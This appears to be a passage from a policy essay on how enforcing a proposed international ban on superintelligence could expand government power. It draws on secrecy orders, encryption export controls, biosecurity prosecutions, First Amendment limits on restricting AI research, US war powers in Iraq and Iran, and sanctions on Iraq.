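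Two studies suggest that secrecy orders change what people invent. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), Daniel Gross examined about 11,000 patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War. Affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, although officials had lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues, found that inventions under secrecy orders led to far fewer later inventions, even after the orders had ended. Critics can cite these findings as lasting damage from a temporary power, while defenders of a ban on superintelligence, who want progress in that field to slow, can cite them as evidence that secrecy works.

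### Foreign colleagues

Export controls can apply to a conversation inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the Commerce Department treats it as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export. A laboratory may therefore need a licence for a Chinese or Iranian student to do work that an American student can do without one. The June 2026 order against Anthropic used the same idea when it barred the company's foreign employees from two of its models.

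Universities escape most of these rules because the regulations exempt published information, ordinary teaching and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists are free to publish. They won this protection after a dispute in 1982, when the Defense Department had about 100 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego because Soviet scientists might learn from them. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the country gained more from openness than from secrecy in most university research. President Reagan made openness national policy in 1985 with a directive that left fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and required agencies to classify any that they had to control.

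Scientists who accept limits on publication lose the exemption. J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force project about controlling drones with electrically charged gas. The project's contract restricted disclosure. A jury convicted Roth under the arms export law in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The MIRI draft would make it an offence to publish certain research even when it has no military sponsor, whereas the freedom to publish now protects university scientists.

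### How encryption escaped

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Encryption turns a message into code that only someone with the right key can read, and intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In 1978 the National Security Agency had the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The order was lifted within months, after he and his university protested publicly.

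Under the export rules, the State Department in 1994 let Americans export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a disk containing the same programs. Federal investigators spent about three years considering charges against Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad over the internet, and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had to sue for the right to publish an encryption method he had devised. Mark and Scher quote his complaint that he was "not free to teach" it or to present it at conferences.

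For a time the US government let companies export only weak encryption. A 40-bit key, the usual limit in the early 1990s, has about a trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, but in July 1998 civil liberties campaigners found one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. As computers improved, the permitted products became too weak for banks and online shops. By 1999 a survey had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls were therefore costing American firms sales without keeping encryption from foreigners.

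President Clinton's administration loosened the rules in steps. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary controls, and in January 2000 it let companies sell products of any strength to most customers after a technical review. It also let people post publicly available source code online if they told the government. Software companies had lobbied hard for the change, and more than half of the House had sponsored a bill to require it. Bernstein's lawsuit added pressure. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 that his source code was speech, but the full court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government changed the regulations before the court could decide again.

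Encryption is a good counterexample to the ratchet effect. The executive gave up a power it had used for decades and did not restore the old controls after September 2001, although some senators wanted it to. But the campaign against the controls succeeded because foreigners were already selling encryption and rich American companies wanted to sell it too. If a worldwide ban on superintelligence worked, AI companies could not complain that foreign rivals were taking their customers, so one of the strongest pressures to relax the rules would disappear.

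### Germs, a scientist and an artist

In late 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Congress responded by making it a crime to possess a dangerous biological agent without a peaceful purpose. A second law, in 2002, required laboratories to register if they held any of several dozen listed germs and toxins. The FBI checks each person who handles these germs and toxins. The law bars people with serious criminal convictions from handling them, along with most visitors from countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

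Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that thirty vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it, and prosecutors brought 69 charges. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 counts. Three of these concerned an unlicensed and mislabelled shipment of plague samples to Tanzania, where he had worked with local doctors. Most of the others concerned drug company payments that the university said he had hidden from it. He lost his job and was sentenced to two years in prison.

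Steve Kurtz, an artist who taught in Buffalo, used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. Robert Ferrell, a geneticist, ordered the bacteria for him, at a cost of $256. When Kurtz's wife died of heart failure in May 2004, the emergency workers he had called noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI searched his home. Prosecutors considered a biological weapons charge but instead accused both men of mail and wire fraud, which carried up to twenty years in prison. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a minor offence and paid a $500 fine. A judge threw out the case against Kurtz in 2008.

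Neither case ended in a conviction for a biological weapons offence. In both, investigators looking for terrorism found and pursued other possible offences, much as prosecutors stretched the chemical weapons law to cover Carol Anne Bond. These cases show how a frightened government may treat one person, but not how the rules affected research as a whole.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research* (2010), Beatrice Dias and colleagues counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and compared them with papers on a common bacterium the rules didn't cover. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and collaborating organisations. But scientists left the field more quickly than those who studied the unregulated bacterium, some American anthrax researchers worked less with foreigners, and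 each paper cost two to five times as much public money. Government funding for biodefence had risen enormously, which explains much of the growth and perhaps some of the extra cost, since new laboratories are expensive. The rules did not stop the research, but they probably made it less efficient.

Most biological controls do not restrict publication. In 2011, however, after two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, an American advisory board asked them to omit the details from their papers. The board relented after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, the Dutch government made one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, obtain an export licence before he sent his manuscript to the American journal *Science*. It relied on European rules meant to prevent the spread of weapons, which have rarely been used to require official permission for a scientific paper.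 A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that judgment two years later without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

### What makes knowledge hard to restrict

The controls differed in how many people already had the knowledge, what else they could do with it, and whether they normally published it.

| Knowledge | Who had it | Other uses | Normal practice | Result of controls |
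|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb design | Weapons scientists in a few countries | Very few | Secrecy | The main idea stayed out of print for about 28 years |
| Encryption | Academics and companies in many countries | Banking, trade and private messages | Publication | Officials lifted most controls by 2000 |
| Work with dangerous germs | University and government laboratories worldwide | Medicines and vaccines | Publication | Officials control samples and staff but few papers |
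| Methods for training AI | Thousands of company researchers and many academics | Almost every industry | Publication in universities, more secrecy in leading companies | Not yet known |

The American rules on nuclear knowledge have bothered few people, mainly because few people want to design bombs. AI methods are closer to encryption. They are useful in almost every industry, universities teach them, and an improvement meant for a medical model may also help a general one. Officials would therefore have to judge many ordinary projects, and Scher and colleagues expect that the list of restricted subjects may grow. The critics' claim holds up well on this point.

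The biological rules suggest a less intrusive approach. Scientists may read almost anything about anthrax, but they need approval to handle it. Governments could likewise let people discuss AI freely but control access to the large computing clusters used to test new methods. This would be less effective against methods that need little computing power.

Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a research ban would change less for their staff than for professors. But the companies keep these secrets because the methods are profitable. If a ban removed the profits, they would have less reason to guard the secrets, and the state would have to do it instead.

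### AI research in American courts

Mark and Scher expect American courts to accept licences for AI models more readily than a ban on research. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement, so his doubts about its research rules are unlikely to come from hostility to a ban. The two see no free-speech problem in hardware controls. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, because people do not read or discuss the individual numbers, which work as instructions to a machine. But they think courts would probably treat training algorithms as speech, especially in universities, because people write, teach and debate them.

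A system that classified AI research would therefore be a prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. That would be harder to show than it was in 1979, when hydrogen bombs had already exploded, because no superintelligence exists. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

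Licensing is easier to defend, and Mark and Scher think it could survive if the law set clear standards, required prompt decisions, let applicants go to court and made the government justify each refusal. Courts would also be more lenient if the rules concerned what a model could do rather than the views it expressed. Even if judges applied their strictest test, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let it forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

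The argument about weights is less secure than it looks, because researchers often publish weights so that others can study a model, and a judge might treat this as scientific exchange even though nobody reads the numbers one by one. The closest recent ruling concerns files for printing plastic guns. A 2018 New Jersey law forbids giving such files to unlicensed people in the state, and the company Defense Distributed challenged it. On 12 February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. In the court's opinion, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) calls the protection of code fresh ground.

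The court rejected the claim that all code is speech and, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), set out five factors for deciding when it is. Defense Distributed lost because it had not given enough facts to show that its files expressed anything. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. An AI company would therefore have to explain what its weights communicate and to whom. A researcher would find it much easier to explain what a readable algorithm communicates.

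The law could still change. In April, the appeals court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court for more time in its *Application for Extension* (2026), which listed the questions the company wanted to raise, including whether code is protected without proof that each file is expressive. The company has since taken the case there, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

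A treaty would not remove these limits, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that an international agreement cannot override the rights in the Constitution. If American judges struck down the research ban, the United States would be breaking its agreement with China, whose courts do not strike down laws for violating free speech. The Chinese government would then have to decide whether to keep silencing its own researchers while American researchers published.

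## What the use of force does to the governments that enforce a ban

American judges are more willing to protect a scientist's paper than to rule on a president's air strike, so whether military enforcement frees leaders from control at home depends mainly on how legislatures respond. Most of the evidence comes from three operations: the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

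### Presidents and the bomb

*Bomb Power* (2010), by the historian Garry Wills, makes the best-known argument that a weapon changed the American constitution, though the argument is about owning the weapon rather than denying it to others. Wills traces the modern presidency to the Manhattan Project, on which Roosevelt's officials spent about $2 billion while hiding its purpose from nearly everyone in Congress. He thinks later presidents copied the method for secret agencies, covert operations and undeclared wars. Only the president could order the use of the bomb, and he might have only minutes to decide, so Americans got used to a commander who was always on duty.

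Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, is more concerned with consent. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) she points out that a conventional war needs a vote in Congress and the cooperation of many soldiers, who can refuse to fight, whereas a nuclear attack needs one person's decision and a few crews. Congress last declared war in 1942. Scarry argues that its power to declare war cannot survive alongside nuclear weapons, and she wants to abolish them.

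Wills and Scarry are right that one person controls the American arsenal, but it is less clear that the bomb caused the wider shift of war powers from Congress to the president. President McKinley sent troops to China in 1900 without asking Congress. Britain has had nuclear weapons since 1952, and its parliament has more say over war now than it did then. In August 2013 the House of Commons refused, by 285 votes to 272, to support strikes on Syria over chemical weapons, and the government dropped the plan.

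Their argument also applies poorly to enforcement, because a president who thinks missiles are incoming has minutes to respond, while a government trying to stop another country from building a weapon usually has months or years. Defenders of a ban on superintelligence could even draw on Scarry's argument, since a ban that worked would keep any leader from having sole control of a superintelligent system. If enforcement frees leaders from their legislatures, it must do so in some other way.

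### Iraq, with a vote

In October 2002, five months before the Iraq war began, Congress authorized President George W. Bush to use force as he thought necessary against the threat from Iraq and to enforce Security Council resolutions, many of which concerned disarmament. The House voted 296 to 133 and the Senate 77 to 23. Internationally, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived the Council's 1990 authorization to use force. The British House of Commons backed the invasion by 412 to 149 on 18 March 2003, two days before it started.

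The executives controlled the evidence for these votes. American intelligence agencies gave Congress a secret estimate of more than ninety pages. The Washington Post later reported that only six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the summary. The public version omitted most of the agencies' doubts. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported, and American inspectors found no stockpiles. The British Parliament saw a short statement that the war was legal, but not the attorney general's longer, more doubtful advice.

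Soldiers, parents of soldiers and members of Congress sued to stop the invasion of Iraq. A federal appeals court dismissed their case, *Doe v. Bush*, a week before the invasion began, because it saw no clear conflict between the president and Congress for judges to resolve.

When the war began, the government questioned about 11,000 Iraqis living in the United States, and for some weeks it detained asylum seekers from more than thirty countries. It gained much larger powers in those years through counter-terrorism. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened searches and surveillance, in October 2001. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' communications without warrants the same month, and the first prisoners reached Guantánamo Bay in January 2002. These measures all came before Congress voted on Iraq, so the war cannot have caused them. Concern about terrorism did more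 to bring about the war than the war did to expand the government's powers at home, because the fear that Iraq might arm terrorists helped Bush win the vote.

### The authorisation that outlived its purpose

The 2002 authorisation, which was meant to disarm Iraq, had no expiry date. It covered the occupation of Iraq until American troops left in 2011, long after anyone feared Iraqi weapons. In July 2014 President Obama's national security adviser told Congress that the government no longer used it and that Congress should repeal it. Two months later the administration cited it as an additional basis for bombing Islamic State, a terrorist group fighting the Iraqi government. In 2020 the Trump administration cited it for the air strike in Baghdad that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general.

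The House voted to repeal the 2002 authorisation in 2021 and the Senate in 2023, but they did not agree on a single bill until the annual defence act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Higgs could count the law's twenty-three-year survival as a ratchet, but a weak one, because Obama and Trump both claimed other legal authority for their strikes and would probably have ordered them without the 2002 law.

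Repealing the Iraq war authorisation did not restrain the president much either. Ten weeks later, Trump went to war with Iran without authorisation from Congress. He could no longer rely on the Iraq law, but *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains that he could still claim authority under the Constitution. Justice Department lawyers had argued under Bush that the president could invade Iraq on his own authority. No president has relied on that opinion, but nobody has formally withdrawn it.

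### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers and a submarine struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the administration notified Congress after the planes had left Iranian airspace. According to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Issues* (2025), some members questioned whether President Trump had the authority to attack. He relied on Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief, and told the UN Security Council that the United States was helping Israel defend itself. Six days after the strikes, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to limit further action.

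Some of the evidence was public because the International Atomic Energy Agency had inspected Iran and reported more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to the level a bomb needs. But inspectors can measure uranium more easily than they can tell whether a government intends to build a bomb. In March Trump's director of national intelligence had told Congress that US intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon, and in June Trump said she was wrong. After someone leaked an early assessment that the strikes had done limited damage, the White House said it would share less classified information with Congress.

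No court ruled on the strikes. U.S. immigration officers announced the arrest of eleven Iranians that weekend, but they used existing law. Israel's government needs no parliamentary vote to start a war, though it must inform the Knesset. Its domestic measures were stricter than those in the United States. During the twelve days of fighting, it closed schools and banned gatherings, and military censors limited what journalists could show of missile damage. These measures responded to Iranian missiles landing in Israeli cities, a danger Americans at home did not face.

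### Iran from February 2026

The war of 2026 aimed at much more than preventing an Iranian bomb. The Carnegie Endowment's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026) lists Iran's leaders and its ballistic missiles as targets alongside the nuclear programme. The first attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Only part of what followed in Washington can therefore count as an effect of enforcing a ban.

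Trump again relied on Article II. Berman and Cole (2026) reported in *Are Trump's strikes against Iran legal?* that the White House offered the public no legal case when the strikes began. The administration gave its fullest account eight weeks later, in a State Department memorandum that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduced as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that the June 2025 conflict had never ended, so the United States did not have to show that a new Iranian attack was imminent. More than 100 international lawyers had called the war a clear violation of the UN Charter, according to The Straits Times' *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*.

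The administration took a very different view of ceasefires when it dealt with Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must end hostilities within sixty days of reporting them unless Congress approves. On 1 May, the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", on the grounds that nobody had exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. But American ships had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April and had fired on an Iranian vessel to disable it. The administration had held in the memorandum that a ceasefire did not end the conflict, yet Trump told Congress that one had ended the hostilities. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since international law and the 1973 act use different tests for when fighting ends, but each gave the president more freedom.

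Earlier presidents also found ways around the sixty-day limit, as Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn't actually constrain presidents* (2026) shows. In Trump's first term, according to PolitiFact, Congress passed resolutions to end American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen and to block further action against Iran after the Soleimani strike, but Trump vetoed both. On 4 March 2026 the Senate voted down a resolution by 53 to 47, and six more failed there before opinion began to shift. On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 to direct Trump to withdraw, and on 23 June the Senate agreed by 50 to 48. This was a concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto, and CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that no such measure had passed both chambers before.

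The resolution had little practical effect. It did not go to the president for signature, so most lawyers think it lacks legal force after the 1983 ruling that also weakened Congress's control over emergencies. Trump ignored it. When he resumed attacks in July, he claimed they were a new conflict with a new sixty-day limit, according to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office. As with an emergency, Congress could bind him only with a law he could veto, so he could continue the war with the support of just over a third of either chamber.

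Party loyalty mattered as much as the law. Trump berated Republican senators at a lunch the day after the June vote, and some then changed sides on a related measure. Two more House resolutions failed in the Senate, 49 to 50 on 24 September and 48 to 51 on 19 November. The November vote followed an election in which about six in ten voters called the war a mistake, according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*.

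The administration also kept much of its reasoning secret. Alaska Native News' *Senate Dems Demand Release of Legal Opinion Behind Trump Lie* reports that senators had to ask for the Justice Department opinion behind the claim that the war had ended. An NBC report cited in Expert's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* says that American and Iranian forces regularly exchanged limited strikes in October and November, and that the administration tried not to publicise them. Voters and lawmakers cannot object to attacks they do not know about. The secrecy does not mean the intelligence was poor. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, blames the president's decisions at each stage, not the agencies' analysis.

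By early December the war had no settlement and no authorisation. The blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels, and Trump said it would last "as long as we need". He also said the United States would be "okay" if Congress refused more money for the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The Pentagon had put the war's cost at $48.3 billion by 13 November. Democrats, who were due to take control of the Senate in January, hoped to use a funding deadline on 11 December to forbid spending on offensive operations. Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) quotes a senator who worried that a president can move money around within the Pentagon.

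The courts may yet rule on whether the war is constitutional. The National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, sued Trump in September, and relatives of Iranians killed in the war joined in November. In December they asked the judge to declare the war unconstitutional without a trial, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*. Judges have usually dismissed such suits because the plaintiffs had not suffered the kind of injury that would let them sue, or because Congress had not clearly opposed the president. The June resolution weakens the argument that Congress has not clearly opposed him. Anderson (2026) thinks the resolution could make judges more willing to hear a case, even though it is not law (*What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*).

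| | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis claimed in American law | The 2002 authorisation and Article II | Article II | Article II |
| Basis claimed in international law | Security Council resolutions | Defence of Israel | Defence of Israel and the United States in a continuing conflict |
| Role of Congress | Approved the war in advance | Senate rejected limits afterwards | Never approved it; both chambers told Trump to withdraw |
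| Evidence and legal reasoning | Secret estimate; public version left out most doubts | Inspectors' figures known; intelligence on intentions disputed | Legal memorandum after eight weeks; Justice Department opinion withheld |
| Courts | Dismissed a suit before the invasion | No ruling | Suit undecided in early December 2026 |
| Measures inside the United States | Interviews and brief detention of asylum seekers | Arrests under existing immigration law | No known equivalent of the Patriot Act |

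Congress had less say in each operation than in the one before, but enforcement may not be the reason. American forces also captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 without a vote in Congress, and nobody presented that as arms control. Trump might have fought Iran without Congress whatever the reason for the war. Early opposition was difficult because few members of Congress wanted to seem tolerant of an Iranian bomb, which is stronger evidence that enforcement helps a president. That reluctance did not protect Trump once petrol prices had risen and American soldiers had died.

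### Methods that come home

In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that a country that controls people abroad will eventually use the same methods on its own citizens, which they call the boomerang effect. Officials can experiment abroad because foreigners cannot vote them out and courts seldom interfere. They return with new skills and a habit of giving orders, and take jobs in police forces and government agencies. They also bring back equipment already developed with war funding.

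The American occupation of the Philippines after 1898 is a strong example of how surveillance methods used abroad can be brought home. Ralph Van Deman, an army officer, helped run an intelligence office there that kept files on Filipino leaders and suspected rebels. In 1917 he founded the army's intelligence branch in Washington, which used similar methods to watch American trade unionists, pacifists and black activists. He kept files on suspected subversives even after he retired.

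A more recent example began in Iraq, where Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer, helped develop cameras that filmed whole cities from the air so that analysts could trace bombers back to where they had come from. He later founded a company that flew similar cameras over Baltimore for the police, without the public's knowledge in 2016 and openly in 2020. The flights ended that October, and the city cancelled the contract in February 2021. Four months later a federal appeals court ruled that the programme had violated constitutional limits on searches. The example fits Coyne and Hall's theory well, although the method did not last in Baltimore.

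It is harder to show that the United States would not have adopted such methods anyway. The country entered the First World War in 1917, and its government would probably have spied on opponents of the war even without any experience in the Philippines. Coyne and Hall also trace heavily armed police units partly to veterans of Vietnam, but serious riots in Los Angeles had just given the city's police a separate reason to form one. Because a list of striking cases cannot show how often methods stayed abroad, a better test would compare police forces that hired many veterans of an occupation with similar forces that hired few, both before and after the war.

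The theory also applies more to some kinds of force than to others. Soldiers who occupy a city learn to search homes and identify suspects, but a bomber crew that destroys an enrichment plant learns almost nothing that police could use. In enforcing a ban on superintelligence, the skills most likely to be used later at home are those of the intelligence officers who find hidden chips, since tools that can locate a secret cluster abroad could also locate one at home.

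### Short operations and seizures at sea

In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, former government lawyers Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) examined reports that presidents have sent to Congress under the War Powers Resolution. Nearly 40 of the reports involved hostilities that presidents described as rescues or defence, and 30 of those operations ended within one or two days. But many were embassy evacuations or rescues of Americans, which have a more obvious end than a campaign against a weapons programme.

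Even a strike that lasts minutes can widen a president's legal power. Congress had not authorised the American, British and French attack on Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018. The British prime minister, Theresa May, also acted without first asking the Commons, which had refused her predecessor's request to use force in Syria five years earlier. The following month the Justice Department published an opinion that made enforcing a weapons ban one of the official reasons for using force without a vote. Under the opinion, the president could act alone because the operation was limited and served important national interests, including deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons.

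Government lawyers rely on such precedents. As Anderson explains, they argue that Congress has accepted a long series of attacks by presidents acting alone, so the practice has become part of the president's constitutional power. Each strike that Congress does not oppose therefore makes the next one easier to justify, even if the earlier strike affected no American at the time.

Stopping ships has had less effect on the governments that do it. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a vessel carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it continue because it had no clear legal right to seize the cargo. The following May Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which more than 100 states have since promised to help stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget. Members promise to act only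 under existing national and international law, so joining gives a government no new power over its citizens.

The United States added agreements with eleven countries that register many of the world's merchant ships, including Panama and Liberia. These let American officers ask for permission to board a suspected ship, and under some of them, a country that doesn't reply within two hours is taken to have consented. Officers target cargoes, which their owners can claim back in court. But governments rarely announce seizures, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials stop the wrong ship. The Senate never voted on the initiative because it is not a treaty.

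The naval blockade of Iran also involves stopping ships, but it is an act of war against a whole country's trade. It has lasted more than 200 days, with one interruption, and needs warships permanently in place. A power to search particular cargoes is much easier to keep narrow.

### Rare strikes and a standing readiness

Bombing a data centre to enforce a ban on superintelligence would take long preparation, even if such strikes were as rare as the ban's defenders might hope. American officers began studying Iran's underground plant at Fordow in 2009, sixteen years before the United States bombed it, and the Air Force bought a bomb suited to such targets. This preparation hardly affected Americans during those years, but it meant that a president could attack within days of deciding to, and he did so without a vote in Congress.

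A short strike can also be the start of a longer conflict. The United States bombed Iraq several times in the 1990s before it invaded, and Rubinstein later treated the June 2025 strikes as part of the same conflict as the 2026 war. The 2018 strikes on Syria, however, did not lead to an invasion. Whether a strike stays isolated depends partly on whether the target rebuilds, which the attacking government cannot fully control. A ban that lasted for decades would give targets many chances to rebuild.

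The draft agreement's Protective Actions would make this readiness permanent for any member able to attack. Such a state would need constant intelligence on foreign data centres and plans for destroying them. It would not need to watch more of its own citizens, unless it used the same tools to look for chips at home. Permanent readiness would probably increase secrecy and executive freedom, the two measures of state power that grew most clearly in the Iran operations.

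The need for speed would not usually justify using force without the legislature's approval. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about twelve days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. Congress has acted faster than that, declaring war on Japan one day after Pearl Harbor and authorising force three days after the attacks of September 2001. But the same data centre would pass the draft's limit within three hours, so a government that waited for proof of a violation could always claim that it had no time to ask the legislature. It would have far more time if it sought approval when satellite images first showed the data centre under construction.

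## What sanctions and strikes do inside the targeted country

Most of the harm from enforcement falls on people in the targeted country, who seldom had any say in the weapons programme that provoked it. Critics of enforced bans add that outside pressure can strengthen the country's rulers. Iraq from 1981 to 2003 is the best test of this claim, because other states bombed, inspected and sanctioned it, and its officials and archives became accessible after its government fell.

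### How pressure could strengthen or weaken a government

Sanctions make goods scarce, and a government that controls imports and rationing can decide who gets them. An attack gives the government a pretext to treat critics as enemy agents, and frightened citizens may accept this. If a government loses a visible weapons plant, it may build a larger hidden one, which costs more and requires more people to keep secrets.

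Pressure could also weaken a government. Devpolicy Blog's *The human rights effect of economic sanctions* (2023) explains that rulers buy loyalty with tax breaks, luxury goods, good housing and high salaries. If sanctions leave too little money for these, insiders may defect and impoverished citizens may join the opposition. The government would then be less able to repress people, though according to the article, sanctions rarely work this way. A review from the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) describes how sanctions can raise unemployment, prices and poverty and lead people to protest. *The causal effect of economic sanctions on political stability* (2025) likewise argues that hardship turns people against their governments.

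Protests give a government a reason to use violence. Wood (2008) notes in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* that weak autocrats are arguably the most likely to respond to threats with force. A government may be killing protesters because it is losing control, so rising repression is poor evidence that sanctions have strengthened it.

### Osirak and the hidden programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons programme, to start one in secret, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method. The programme was very inefficient, yet after ten years Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

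Estimates of the programme's growth vary. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. By another widely quoted estimate, staff grew more than 17-fold, from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000 people, and funding grew 25-fold, from $400 million to $10 billion. But the $10 billion seems to be a total for the decade, so annual spending probably grew by much less.

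Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980 and might have wanted a bomb even without the strike. Still, the secret programme began within months of the strike, and it enriched uranium, which did not require another foreign reactor. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that air strikes may halt a programme for a time but can drive it underground, leaving the attacker with a false sense of security.

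The larger programme increased secrecy much more than it changed Iraqis' daily lives, because Iraq was already a police state. Before the raid, the security services had tortured and imprisoned Hussain al-Shahristani, a leading nuclear scientist, and detained his colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had protested about the arrest. The raid made Jafar more valuable to the state, and a few months later Saddam released him to run the new programme.

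### Hiding weapons from inspectors

After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition for lifting sanctions. That summer Iraqi officials secretly destroyed most of their chemical and biological weapons and kept few records, so they later had trouble proving that the weapons were gone. They also hid equipment and documents. The Special Security Organisation did much of this work. It protected Saddam and watched his officials, and his son Qusay came to control it. Its men moved files between sites and spied on inspectors to learn where they would go next. In September 1991, when inspectors found papers about the nuclear programme, Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

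In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to crates of documents on a chicken farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. He returned to Iraq the next February and was killed within days. His defection is good evidence that pressure can divide a ruling family, but Saddam remained in power for another seven years.

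When inspectors began to investigate how Iraq had concealed its weapons, they sought access to presidential sites and to the units that guarded Saddam. Like the Soviet leaders who rejected the Baruch Plan, he had reason to see inspection as a threat to his rule. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the Iraqi security forces' headquarters along with suspected weapons sites. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those forces. The MIRI draft agreement would leave most detection to national intelligence services, so a government that feared overthrow would have a similar motive to hide things, even if it had stopped the banned work.

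Concealment gave Iraq's security services an important task and another reason to watch scientists, but it did not give Saddam complete control. Braut-Hegghammer's later article *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes how Iraqi leaders struggled to get subordinates to cooperate with inspectors after years of ordering them to hide things. Foreign governments took the resulting confusion as proof that Iraq still had banned weapons.

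### Rations and child deaths

Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food before the UN imposed sanctions in August 1990 (Dyson and Cetorelli, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, 2017). The government quickly began rationing. Each registered household could collect flour, rice, sugar, cooking oil and other basics every month from a state-approved local shopkeeper. Most families came to depend on these rations as incomes collapsed. National output per person fell from around $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000).

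Rationing in Iraq probably saved many lives, but it also gave officials a detailed register of the population and control over rations that every family feared losing. They could withhold ration cards from the families of army deserters. The register was good enough that election officials based the 2005 voter roll on it, two years after Saddam fell.

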